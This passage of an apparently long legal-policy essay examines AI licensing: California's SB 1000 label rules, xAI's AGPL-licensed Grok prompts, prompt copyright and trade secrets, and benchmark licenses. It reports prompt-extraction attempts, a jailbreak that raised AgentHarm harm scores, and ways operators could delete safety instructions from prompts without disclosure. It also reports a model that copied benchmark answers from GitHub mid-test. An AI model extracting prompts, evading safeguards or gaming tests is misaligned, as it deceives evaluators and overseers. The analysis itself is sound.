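The revocation rule was poorly suited to openly released models. Earlier drafts of SB 1000 would have made it stricter. One cut the time for revoking a license from 96 hours to 48, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 1000 (Becker)*. A later draft allowed 72 hours but still required termination. GitHub, Mozilla and other companies objected that this requirement conflicted with open-source licensing.

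*SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now* objects that a developer who releases a model under MIT or Apache 2.0 cannot revoke the license because someone broke a California statute, and cannot order downstream users to stop sharing copies. This is clearest for Apache 2.0, which describes its copyright license as irrevocable. MIT does not use that word, but it also gives the developer no stated power to end the license. A developer could write a new license that ended if someone removed the labels, much as Nvidia's ends if someone sues. Such a license would restrict how people modify the model, so it would be hard to call open source.

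Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026), a template letter for supporters to send to their state senators, disputed the companies' claim, arguing that even the GPL already accounts for such laws. Under the sections it cites, anyone who cannot obey both the GPL and another legal duty may not distribute the program at all. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it is little help to a developer who wants to keep distributing. A developer whose system contained other people's GPL code would have had to stop, because adding the compulsory term would have broken the GPL.

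The final text avoids most of this problem, because a developer can now send a notice instead of ending the license. Suppose a small lab releases an image model under Apache 2.0, and a company builds a phone app on it that leaves out the labels. A user sends the lab proof. The lab has 72 hours to notify the company, which then has 96 hours to restore the labels or withdraw the app. The process can take up to a week and leaves the lab's license unchanged.

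The company's duty to stop now comes from the statute instead of the license. The duty would apply even if a court held that nobody owns the model's weights, and it covers copies and modified versions. Henderson and Lemley had used the original act as an example of legislators trusting license terms too much. SB 1000 moves California closer to the direct regulation they prefer, though it still relies on developers to pass on what they know.

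The lab will often not know about a violation, because it does not have to monitor or investigate anyone. It has to act only if it can identify the licensee, so if an anonymous user posts a version of the model that does not label its images, the lab has nobody to notify. A lab that wants to avoid the paperwork also has some reason not to look for violations.

A different part of the act may do more about anonymous copies. From January 1, 2027, websites that offer models for download in California may not knowingly provide a system that doesn't add the required labels. Legislators added this rule in 2025, and Morrison Foerster does not list it among the changes in SB 1000. A site like Hugging Face can stop further downloads of a model, regardless of who uploaded it or what its license allows. But the rule covers only labeling, so a model that has lost its refusals can stay online as long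 as it labels its images.

### The European marking code

The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output, including text. This requirement has applied since August 2, 2026, with a transition period until December 2 for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for violations (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*).

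The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code by independent experts, contains specific license terms. The EU AI Act does not require them, but companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

Signatories of the code agree to prohibit people from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata markings, which are labels stored in a file alongside its content. They can put this ban in their terms, their use policy or the system's documentation. They do not have to revoke anyone's license, and the code states that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed". Unlike Meta's ban on removing safety measures, the code makes an exception for legitimate work such as security audits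 and research.

The code requires even less for models under free and open-source licenses. The developer only has to tell users in the documentation that they should leave the markings in place, and the license does not change. A developer can therefore release an image model under Apache 2.0 and satisfy this part of the code with one sentence in the documentation.

In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), three chairs of the European code described the European rules as aligned with California's. That was fair about labels but not about licenses. California then required companies to revoke a license within 96 hours, while under the European code a warning was enough. SB 1000 has narrowed the difference, although a California licensee who ignores a notice can still be reported to the attorney general.

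The European drafters had considered relying less on instructions. Their first draft suggested that developers of open-weight models build the marking into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. A model trained this way would mark its output even for people who had never seen its license or documentation. When the drafters considered dropping the measure, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) urged them to keep it. The final code only encourages developers to put watermarks in the model itself.

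## xAI's system prompts under a copyleft license

In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the system prompts of its Grok chatbot under the AGPL, a copyleft license written for online services. System prompts are an odd thing to license because they are mostly ordinary English, anyone can reword them, and copyright may not cover them. But many developers use them to tell a model what to refuse, so a license that required others to disclose their edits could reveal that a safeguard had been deleted.

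### The unauthorized edit of May 14

In mid-May 2025, Grok, which answers questions from users of the social network X, began adding remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation that someone had bypassed its review process at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 and changed the bot's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or say exactly what had changed.

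Something similar had happened in February, when an employee changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone. Igor Babuschkin of xAI responded in a since-deleted post that "we do not protect our system prompts for a reason", explaining that users should be able to see what the company asks of Grok.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish the prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks on employees' edits and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) nonetheless called xAI the first leading AI company to make its prompts public.

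xAI chose the AGPL for the prompts but Apache 2.0 for most of its other public projects, and it does not seem to have explained the difference. In July 2026 it released the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, under Apache 2.0 (Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). That release included the tool's own system prompt. A company can therefore delete a safety instruction from the Grok Build prompt without showing anyone the result, while the same edit to the chatbot's prompt might oblige it to publish.

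### Text missing from the published history

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI blamed instructions that included a line telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That month, Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line does not appear in the history of the published prompts. He noted that xAI updated the repository by hand and urged the company to automate this so that the repository updated whenever a new prompt went live.

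xAI did publish other changes that month. One told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, after the model had searched the web for its surname and answered "Hitler" (Willison (2025)). The repository was therefore in use, but it was incomplete in the case where outsiders most needed it.

The AGPL could not have prevented this. Its duties apply to "you", which the license defines as each licensee, and xAI does not need a license to use text it owns. xAI can run a secret version of its own prompt, or stop publishing altogether, without violating the license. xAI made the commitment to publish in a post on X, and the license did not strengthen it.

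In a September 2026 copy of xAI's GitHub account, the repository had 27 open proposals for changes from users. If xAI had accepted a substantial piece of someone else's wording under the AGPL, the license would have bound xAI too. It would have needed that person's permission to use the wording, and would have had to publish later modified versions that contained it. A company can easily avoid this by rejecting outside text or by asking contributors for broader rights.

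xAI seems to have stopped maintaining the repository. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute still credited the company with regularly releasing Grok's full prompts. By September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as xAI's account is now called, gave November 18, 2025 as the date of the last update. The company had updated three of its other projects that same September. Willison (2026) describes Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, which also suggests that he no longer counts xAI.

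The wording of a prompt can matter in court even when nobody has broken a license. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI under privacy and data protection law over sexualized images that users made of her with Grok in January 2026. She wants the court to order technical measures that stop Grok from generating images of her. Her lawyers allege that the system prompt placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and instructed the model to "assume good intent", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). An accurate public record of the prompt would make this allegation much easier to prove.

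Regulation can also apply directly to the developer that wrote the prompt. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to include the system prompt in a report on the model. That report goes to the regulator, so the public may never see it.

### The network-use rule

Section 13 is the important part of the license for everyone except xAI. The *GNU Affero General Public License v3.0*, as listed in SPDX's public catalog of software licenses, requires anyone who modifies the program to have the modified version prominently offer its source code as a free download to "all users interacting with it remotely through a computer network".

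According to the lawyer Kyle Mitchell's *Reading AGPL* (2021), the duty applies only if the operator has modified the program and the modified version supports interaction over a network. A company that runs an AGPL program without modifying it owes its users nothing under section 13.

Attaching the duty to modification seems a strange choice for a license meant to open up online services. Mitchell suspects that the Free Software Foundation did not want to restrict running software, because it regards the freedom to run a program for any purpose as fundamental. Copyright law clearly gives owners power over modification, so the foundation attached the duty there instead.

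The drafters expected programmers to close part of the gap by adding a feature to the software. A blogging program, for example, can put a link to its own source code on every page. An operator who removes the link has modified the program and must offer the code in some other way. xAI could similarly have added a line telling Grok to give users the address of the published prompts when they asked about its instructions. Anyone who deleted that line would have triggered section 13.

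Mitchell describes another gap that would also apply to prompts. If one person modifies a program and gives it to another, who runs it without further changes, the second person can argue that section 13 does not apply because they modified nothing. The license also does not require anyone to send changes back to the original developer, so xAI might never see the edited prompt.

The foundation's explanation, the GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL*, concedes that users cannot learn from one program's source code what else is running on the server. With a chatbot, they might not know that a second model rewrites the replies or that the operator has switched off a filter.

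### Deleting a safety instruction

Suppose an operator copies Grok's prompt from GitHub, deletes the sentence telling the model to refuse to help with crimes, and then uses the edited prompt with another company's model in a public chatbot. Whether the operator must show users the edited prompt depends on several definitions in the license.

The AGPL applies to "any copyrightable work" released under it, so it can cover a text that is not software. If the prompt is not copyrightable, the operator needs no permission and can ignore the license. If it is copyrightable, an operator who copies the long prompt but leaves out one sentence has almost certainly modified it. The license defines modifying as copying or adapting a work in a way that needs copyright permission, other than by making an exact copy.

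The harder question is whether users interact with the prompt. They type into a website, whose software adds each message to the prompt and sends both to the model. The operator could argue that users interact with the website and the model, and that the prompt is just a document the model reads. xAI could reply that the prompt affects every answer and was written for exactly this kind of service. It could also point to the form of the files, which GitHub lists as Jinja, a template language that mixes text with commands, such as one that includes a paragraph only for certain users. A court could go either way, but xAI's reading seems better, because under the operator's reading section 13 would have no effect on a prompt released on its own.

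If section 13 applies, the operator must at least offer users the edited prompt, because the license treats a work already in source form as its own source. It is less clear whether the operator must also share the surrounding code. The Public Prompt License, a small project that writes licenses for prompts, considers the AGPL ambiguous about what the operator of an AI agent must share. General-purpose code that can load any prompt is probably a separate work, while code written specifically to fill in the blanks in Grok's templates is closer to being part of the same work as the prompt. The license would almost certainly not cover the model's weights, because the operator's model existed before the prompt and does not contain it.

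Small changes to the example can remove the duty:

| What the operator does | Must it offer users the prompt? |
|---|---|
| Uses xAI's prompt unchanged, with a model that tends to ignore the safety instruction | No, because it has not modified the prompt |
| Deletes the instruction but is the only user of the chatbot | No, because there are no other users to receive an offer |
| Uses a version from which someone else deleted the instruction | Arguably not, because someone else made the change |
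| Leaves xAI's file intact and sends the model a second file canceling the instruction | Unclear; a court would have to decide whether the two texts form one work |
| Writes its own prompt from the same ideas | No, unless it follows xAI's wording too closely |

As with GPL code, an operator that does owe its users the prompt can comply by publishing the shortened text, without restoring the sentence.

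xAI would also have to find out about the edit. People often try to extract a hidden prompt by asking the model for it, but the results are unreliable. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, then available only on a plan costing $300 a month, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison later added that this might have been a display fault. When another user did get a prompt out of it, he could not rule out that the model had found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web. If experienced users cannot tell which instructions xAI's own product is running, they will have similar trouble with a copy.

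In *From GPL to Prompts* (2025), the programmer Huan Li sketches a license that would close some of these gaps. Its service version would require anyone who offers an AI agent to the public to show users the agent's complete prompts, including its tool descriptions and example dialogues, even if the operator had not changed them. The operator could remove passwords and other secrets. This requirement would cover the unmodified prompt and probably the second file too. Li calls the license a draft in need of legal review. It applies only to a prompt's actual wording, so an operator who rewrote the prompt could still avoid it.

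### Copyright in a prompt and in its output

Whether the AGPL can apply to a system prompt depends on whether copyright covers the prompt, which people often confuse with whether copyright covers what a model produces from it. The license extends to a program's output only if the output contains enough of the licensed work to count as a copy or an adaptation. The AGPL would therefore cover a reply in which a chatbot recited its system prompt, but not a soup recipe it wrote.

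The US Copyright Office treated prompts and outputs differently in its January 2025 report on copyright and AI. It accepted that a sufficiently creative prompt may be copyrightable, as it had said in 2023. But it maintained its view that writing a prompt does not make a person the author of the output, at least with the technology then generally available. In one example, a detailed prompt described a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The model determined the cat's breed, coloring and pose, and added an unrequested human hand. The Office thought that revising a prompt many times would not change the analysis, though a person can still own creative changes they make to the output.

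The Office's report does not bind courts, and it focuses on outputs. It does not settle how much creativity a prompt needs or discuss system prompts in any detail.

One argument for protection is that a system prompt is a literary work, which in copyright law includes any original text. An instruction manual can qualify, so it is hard to see why a long document should lose protection because it is written for a model.

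The other view treats a system prompt as code. The US copyright statute defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions "used directly or indirectly in a computer" to bring about a certain result. A system prompt fits this definition fairly well, and a Jinja template fits it even better. Li takes this view and describes prompts as source code written in English. The law already classes programs as literary works, so calling a prompt code makes little difference to whether it can be protected at all.

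When courts compare two programs, they commonly filter out the parts that efficiency or outside requirements dictated, and then compare what is left. This could affect how much of a system prompt copyright protects, because many prompts would lose a lot of text this way. For example, the Grok 4 Heavy prompt that Willison reproduced contains lines telling the model that it can analyze posts on X and files that users upload, which are facts about the product in about the plainest words available.

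A developer may also have tested ten versions of a safety instruction and kept the one the model followed most often. That work could be valuable, but it weakens the copyright claim because the developer chose the words for their effect on the model, not for their expression. If a model drafted the instruction, as is increasingly likely, there may be no human author to hold the copyright.

### Short image prompts and long system prompts

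In 2025 the Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai rejected a plaintiff's claim to copyright in six sets of prompts for the image generator Midjourney, ruling that they were not protected works. The prompts listed elements such as an artistic style, a subject and materials, with little grammatical or logical connection between them. The court found that they amounted to ideas and instructions for a picture, and that the choice and order of the words did not show an author's individuality.

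In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court had protected an image made with Stable Diffusion, partly because the user's choice of prompts and settings reflected personal judgment. Chinese law could therefore protect a picture but not the prompt behind it, while the US Copyright Office's approach might lead to the opposite result. Neither Chinese decision binds other courts, and both depended heavily on their facts.

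The Shanghai court's reasons apply much less well to a long system prompt. An image prompt such as "watercolor, old harbor, morning fog, soft light" has no sentence structure, and many people would independently use most of its words. A system prompt can run to thousands of words, with full sentences, explanations and examples in a deliberate order. Its writer must decide which situations to cover, how to explain conflicts between rules and what tone to take, so two teams working separately would not write the same document.

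But the safety instructions may be the least protected part. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), a US appeals court refused to protect a rule for entering a sweepstakes, although the defendant had copied it almost word for word. Such a simple rule could be stated in only a few ways, so protecting the wording would in practice have given the plaintiff control of the rule. "Do not give instructions for making explosives" can also be stated in only a few ways. xAI might hold copyright in the whole prompt and still have no claim against someone who copied only that sentence.

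Paraphrase is an even bigger weakness. An operator could ask a language model to reword and reorder Grok's entire prompt, leaving out whatever the operator disliked. A close paraphrase of a long text can still infringe if it follows the original's expression and structure, but courts tend to give mostly functional texts "thin" protection, which stops only nearly identical copies. Unlike a novel, a system prompt may work just as well after being paraphrased, so the operator loses little by rewriting it and then doesn't have to share the changes.

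### Trade secrecy instead of copyright

A company that wants stronger control over its prompts can keep them secret. US trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection can extend to the methods and ideas in a prompt, so a competitor who obtained the prompt improperly could still be liable after rewording it. But the law allows people to discover a secret independently or by reverse engineering a product.

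In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool that answers doctors' medical questions, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that someone at Pathway had posed as a health professional to get access, then entered questions designed to make the model reveal its system prompt. It claimed theft of trade secrets, breach of its terms of use, and violations of hacking and anti-circumvention laws.

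OpenEvidence's case against Pathway could have settled whether prompting a model to reveal its system prompt is improper or just a form of reverse engineering. OpenEvidence had a fairly good argument because Pathway allegedly used a false identity. It would be harder to sue a registered user who simply asked the chatbot for its instructions and got them. But no court seems to have ruled on whether the prompt was a trade secret. Doximity, another company that sells AI tools to doctors, bought Pathway later that year.

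Publication ends trade secret protection. Once xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub, anyone could lawfully learn them, and xAI could not make them secret again by deleting the repository. Babuschkin's statement that xAI did not protect its prompts would also have made it hard for the company to argue that it had taken reasonable steps to hide the earlier ones. The effect of an accidental disclosure is less clear, as Anthropic discovered when the source code of its programming tool Claude Code leaked.

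A developer therefore has to choose between stronger legal control and outside scrutiny. If OpenEvidence keeps its prompt secret, doctors cannot check whether it includes an instruction to admit uncertainty about a dose. Secrecy has some safety value, because refusal rules may be easier to get around when people can read them. But that is a weak reason to hide the whole prompt, since a safeguard that fails once people read it is not very reliable.

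Companies can also publish part of a prompt and withhold the rest. Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and mobile apps but not the service that programmers use to build on Claude, according to the Future of Life Institute. They also leave out descriptions of the model's tools. The institute found no comparable disclosure by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or the three Chinese developers it examined in November 2025.

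### Behavior documents in the public domain

Anthropic and OpenAI have given up nearly all legal control over two documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution describes the values and conduct the company wants from Claude and is used in training. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave and which instructions should prevail when they conflict. Both are much longer than a typical safety instruction and contain a lot of explanation, so their copyright would probably have been stronger than the copyright in xAI's prompts.

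OpenAI has released the Model Spec under CC0 since February 2025, and Anthropic released its constitution under CC0 in January 2026. CC0 is a Creative Commons document that owners use to waive copyright as far as the law allows. Where a country does not permit a full waiver, CC0 serves as an unconditional license. Anyone can copy, change or sell the two documents, or train a model on them, without giving credit.

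A rival lab could remove the passages about human oversight from Anthropic's constitution and train a model on the rest without having to tell anyone. If the constitution were licensed under the AGPL, the lab would have to publish its edited version if it distributed it, or possibly if it offered a service based on it. But training on a text is not clearly the same as distributing it or letting users interact with it, so the lab might not have to publish the edited version even then.

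CC0 helps a safety technique spread for the same reason a permissive license does. Mitchell writes that section 13 scares corporate lawyers at internet companies, so a cautious company might refuse to let its engineers copy even a good refusal rule from Grok's prompt. The license deters such companies but gives xAI little control, because an operator can easily paraphrase a prompt.

The waiver does not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to follow their own documents or to publish later versions. It also does not waive trademark rights, so a company could cut the safety passages from Anthropic's constitution and use the result freely, but could not market it under Anthropic's name.

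## Licenses on benchmarks and safety tests

Anthropic and OpenAI want other labs to copy their behavior documents, but the publisher of a test has to be more careful. If a model sees the answers during training, which researchers call contamination, it can score well without the ability the test measures. Scores also stop being comparable if people alter a test but keep its name. And a test for dangerous abilities can help someone build them, since a program that grades an agent's attempts at fraud can also be used to train a model to get better at fraud.

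Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, tried to use copyleft against contamination. AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, restricts what people may use it for.

### The copyleft code in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench, a benchmark by academic researchers, gives an AI agent a real problem from an open-source project and checks its solution with the project's own tests. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents Scale AI's harder successor, which has 1,865 problems from 41 code repositories.

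SWE-Bench Pro measures coding ability, but its results can affect safety decisions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says such measurements inform decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, put the test on its public dashboard partly to inform safety discussions, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

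| Set | Problems | Source of the code | What Scale AI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 copyleft repositories | Problems and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other copyleft repositories | Nothing; it keeps the set to check for overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories from startups | Scores only |

Deng and colleagues assumed that AI companies readily train on code under permissive licenses but avoid copyleft code, because its terms create "legal barriers" to using it for commercial training. Scale AI's research site, Scale Labs, calls the choice of license a "legal deterrent". The assumption has some basis. BigCode, for example, left copyleft code out of The Stack, its public collection of code for training models.

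Like the public set, the held-out set relies on the assumption that copyleft kept its code out of training data. Its problems are secret, but they come from open-source projects, so a model may have trained on the code and the original fixes. The set can show whether developers have tuned their models to the 731 public problems, but it is less useful for testing the assumption about copyleft. Only the commercial set uses code that was never public.

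### What copyleft says about training

The GPL does not forbid training. Most of its duties apply only when someone passes a copy on, so it probably allows an AI company to download Ansible, an automation program in the public set, and copy it for training.

The company would have obligations under the license only if the trained model counted as a work based on Ansible and the company distributed the model. Selling online access while keeping the weights private would not count as distribution. The AGPL covers online services, but only if the model counts as a modified version of the licensed program. Copyleft therefore poses the greatest legal risk to developers who publish their weights and does less to deter closed developers, which have often had the highest scores.

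Fair use could remove even that risk. In the June 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta, both judges considered training on books highly transformative, which favors fair use. The judge in Anthropic's case refused to excuse its library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Owners of GPL code could not rely on the piracy exception, since anyone may lawfully download their code.

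The ruling in Meta's case leaves copyright owners more room to argue against fair use, because the judge thought a model could harm the market for the works it trained on by flooding it with substitutes. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware had rejected a fair-use defense from Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal rulings to train a competing legal search tool. A company that trained on Ansible to sell a replacement for it would have a weaker fair-use defense than one training a general coding model. But Ross's tool did not generate text, and none of the three cases involved open-source code, so how they apply to the GPL is still uncertain.

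### Signs of contamination

SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI released in 2024, had the leakage problem that Scale AI wanted to avoid. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models only a problem's ID number and a few pieces of its description. For each model, more than 65% of the problems showed clear evidence of leakage, and the model could recall parts of the fix or tests for more than 18%.

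OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but copyleft has not kept that test free of contamination either. In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says its memorization screens flagged some problems in SWE-Bench Pro and two related tests, but does not say how many. Opus 4.7 still led Opus 4.6 when Anthropic excluded the flagged problems, so memorization probably does not explain the lead, though it could have raised both models' scores.

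*AgentSeal*, an audit, reports that text from the reference solutions appears in other public repositories for 234 of the 731 problems. The audit stresses that this does not show that any model trained on those copies. Some copies may be newer than the models. Only 12 problems matched the audit tool's index of likely training text. The audit also says that 76 of the test's source repositories are probably in a large public collection of code, which is hard to reconcile with the public set's total of only 11 repositories.

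A license-based defense can fail even when no one decides to ignore the license. A student might paste a GPL file into a course project and leave out the notice. A company that filters its training data by license would then have no reason to exclude that copy.

Models can also look up answers during the test. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 problems it had solved. Only 237 of those results held up when GitHub was blocked. Copyleft does not prevent this, since its purpose is to keep source code available. Dan and colleagues responded by cutting off the agent's network access, removing the fixes from each project's history and grading every answer in a fresh copy of the environment. They acknowledge that these measures do not prevent memorization during training.

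Choosing newer code reduces memorization but doesn't eliminate it. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models on RepoBench, using 580 repositories created around or after the models' training cutoffs. Depending on the model, 68 to 82 repositories showed signs of memorization. Chance alone would produce about 29 at the statistical threshold used, and the excess suggests that new projects reuse a lot of old code.

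The scores cannot show how much copyleft helped. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of the commercial ones. They attribute the gap to the commercial problems being harder, but contamination could also produce it. OpenAI says that frontier models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public set in eight months, but nobody can tell from a repository's license how much of that rise came from memorization.

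### AgentHarm's limit on purpose

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents will carry out 110 harmful tasks, such as ordering a fake passport. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan AI and several universities wrote the tasks and expanded them into 440 variants. The agents use imitation tools, so no real seller receives the order. The test measures whether an agent refuses and, if an attacker has tricked it into helping, whether it can still complete the task.

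*Membrane* (2026), which used AgentHarm to evaluate a defense for agents, describes the test's license as MIT with an added clause that limits use to improving the safety and security of AI systems. A fraudster who used AgentHarm's grading programs to train a better fraud agent would clearly violate that clause.

The clause does much less to prevent contamination. If a company trained its model on every public AgentHarm task until the model refused them all, the model would arguably be safer, so the clause would allow the training. But the model's next AgentHarm score would be a poor measure of how it handles unfamiliar requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues doubt that memorizing the public tasks would help much, because the grading programs check several steps, not just one answer. That is a good reason to doubt that memorization would help a model complete the tasks, but a model only has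 to recognize a task to refuse it.

A license term that limits the purpose of use is also hard to apply to research on attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the test partly to compare jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. One simple jailbreak template raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score from 13.5% to 68.7%. A criminal choosing between two jailbreaks would run the same test as a researcher studying them, and the publishers cannot see who runs a downloaded copy or why.

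If the publishers found a violation, they would have a clearer copyright claim than Meta has over model weights, because people wrote all the tasks by hand. If the clause limits the permission itself, copying the tasks to train a fraud agent would be unlicensed. The fraudster could still argue fair use or write new tasks based on the same ideas.

Another difficulty is that the MIT license lets people use the software "without restriction", which contradicts any limit on what it is used for. Neo4j had a similar conflict when it added a restriction to the AGPL. AgentHarm's position is better than Neo4j's, since courts usually prefer a specific term to a general one, and the MIT license, unlike the AGPL, has no sentence that lets recipients remove added restrictions.

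The data terms in *NEXUS* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents that use tools, are hard to reconcile. They allow use only for research on agent safety and exclude training models to get around safety monitors. But they also let people redistribute the data under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons license that allows any use, including commercial use, if the user gives credit. Redistributors must keep the original notice, so later recipients get a notice that restricts uses the license allows. A lab that wants to limit what its data is used for would do better to put all its terms in one license.

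### Canary strings, gated access and private tasks

AgentHarm supplements its license with a canary string, a unique piece of text in its repository that AI companies can search for when they assemble training data. A company that finds the string can leave that file out. If a model reproduces the string, it has probably trained on files that contained it.

A canary string works only if companies look for it and people copy it along with the test. In 2023 OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a large benchmark with a canary string, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. If someone posts ten AgentHarm tasks on a blog without the string, neither the filter nor the later check will catch them.

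Gated access requires people to identify themselves or accept terms before they download a test. This keeps out programs that automatically collect web pages for training, and gives the publisher a record of who downloaded the test and a stronger contract claim against them. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, asks users to agree not to post examples online. As with Meta's license for Llama, anyone who gets an unofficial copy has not agreed to the terms.

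Private tasks give the strongest protection. Andriushchenko and colleagues withheld 132 of AgentHarm's 440 tasks. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on comparable private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public ones. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) withholds a larger share of its coding test, publishing 24 tasks and keeping 76 private.

Even private tasks can leak, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's server. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran their private tasks through their own cloud deployment, which did not share the questions with the models' developers. They planned to use these tasks only on models they could test without developers logging the questions, which could exclude some of the models most in need of testing.

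Secrecy also makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken. In one, the instructions called for a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two. Outsiders could find this because Scale AI had published the task, but they cannot examine the 858 held-out problems. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), the software researcher Jatin Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" as a partial solution. The trail would include the results of audits and leakage checks, and a separate score on any cleaner subset. A publisher could release much of this without revealing its private tasks.

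### Permissive terms for safety tests

AgentHarm's clause is unusual among widely used safety tests, most of which have permissive licenses. *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024), *HARC* (2026) and *LPS-Bench* (2026) list the licenses on safety material they use or release.

| Material | Purpose | License | Listed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Testing responses to harmful requests | MIT | *HARC* |
| JailbreakBench | Comparing jailbreaks | MIT | *HARC* |
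| HarmBench | Testing refusals under automated attack | MIT | *Membrane* |
| AgentDojo | Testing agents against instructions hidden in data | MIT | *Agent-SafetyBench* |
| ToolEmu | Finding accidental harm by agents | Apache 2.0 | *Agent-SafetyBench* |
| LPS-Bench | Testing the safety of agents' long plans | MIT | *LPS-Bench* |
| AgentHarm | Testing agents on harmful tasks | MIT with a limit on purpose | *Membrane* |
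| WildGuardMix | Training and testing safety filters | ODC-BY, which requires credit | *HARC* |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Training models to answer safely | CC BY-NC 4.0, noncommercial use only | *HARC* |

A safety test becomes more useful as more developers run it, because there are more scores to compare. Permissive licenses make it easier for developers to run the test, and also let programmers build it into other tools and publish corrected versions.

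Under PKU-SafeRLHF's noncommercial license, a company needs separate permission to use the data to make a commercial chatbot safer. The company may instead pay for similar data or do less safety training. Publishing material without any license restricts its use even more, because copyright law then gives other people very little permission to copy it. LPS-Bench found no license for one earlier resource and described that resource's status as unresolved.

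Permissive licenses such as MIT allow companies to train on a test. If training is fair use, a stricter license would not stop them, so the publisher gives up little by choosing a permissive one. Canary strings and private tasks work equally well under any license.

The case for restrictions is stronger if a test contains dangerous information, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. Even then, the publisher would do better to withhold that part than to publish it with a ban on misuse.

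### Protecting a test's name

Two teams separately corrected errors in SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues, of Scale AI and Reflection AI, corrected 391 public problems and dropped 89, leaving 642 in version 2. The other team revised 102 problems and called the result SWE-Bench Pro Verified. Companies can therefore report scores on three tests with almost the same name.

Correcting a benchmark can change its scores a great deal. In one group of 27 problems whose instructions Dan and colleagues corrected, every AI system in their earlier runs had failed the same 18. After the corrections, all the frontier systems solved 15 of them. A license that banned modification would have kept scores comparable but left the errors in place.

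Other publishers also reuse the names of well-known benchmarks. Scale AI took the name SWE-bench from a different group of researchers, and Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses it too. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 tasks based on the idea of Meta's 200-task ProgramBench. These names aren't necessarily misleading, but a buyer who sees only a percentage in an advertisement could easily confuse the tests.

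Trademark law, unlike copyright, can protect a test's name if the public associates that name with a particular source. A publisher could release a test under the MIT license, which lets anyone change it, and reserve the name for the official version. Other people could still truthfully say that they had modified that test. The law gives less protection to descriptive names, though, and "SWE-bench" is short for "software engineering benchmark". An owner who has tolerated many similar names will also find it harder to object to the next one.

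MLCommons, an industry group, already uses a trademark this way for MLPerf, its tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. A company that publishes an MLPerf result without the group's review must say that MLCommons has not verified it.

An older dispute shows that trademark can work better than copyright. Sun Microsystems let Microsoft use its Java software and a "Java Compatible" logo on the condition that Microsoft's products passed Sun's compatibility tests. Sun sued in 1997, and in March 1998 a federal judge barred Microsoft from using the logo on products that had failed. Sun's copyright claim was less successful. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit set aside a later order because the judge had not decided whether the compatibility terms were conditions or covenants. The judge then ruled that they were covenants but renewed the order under unfair competition law.

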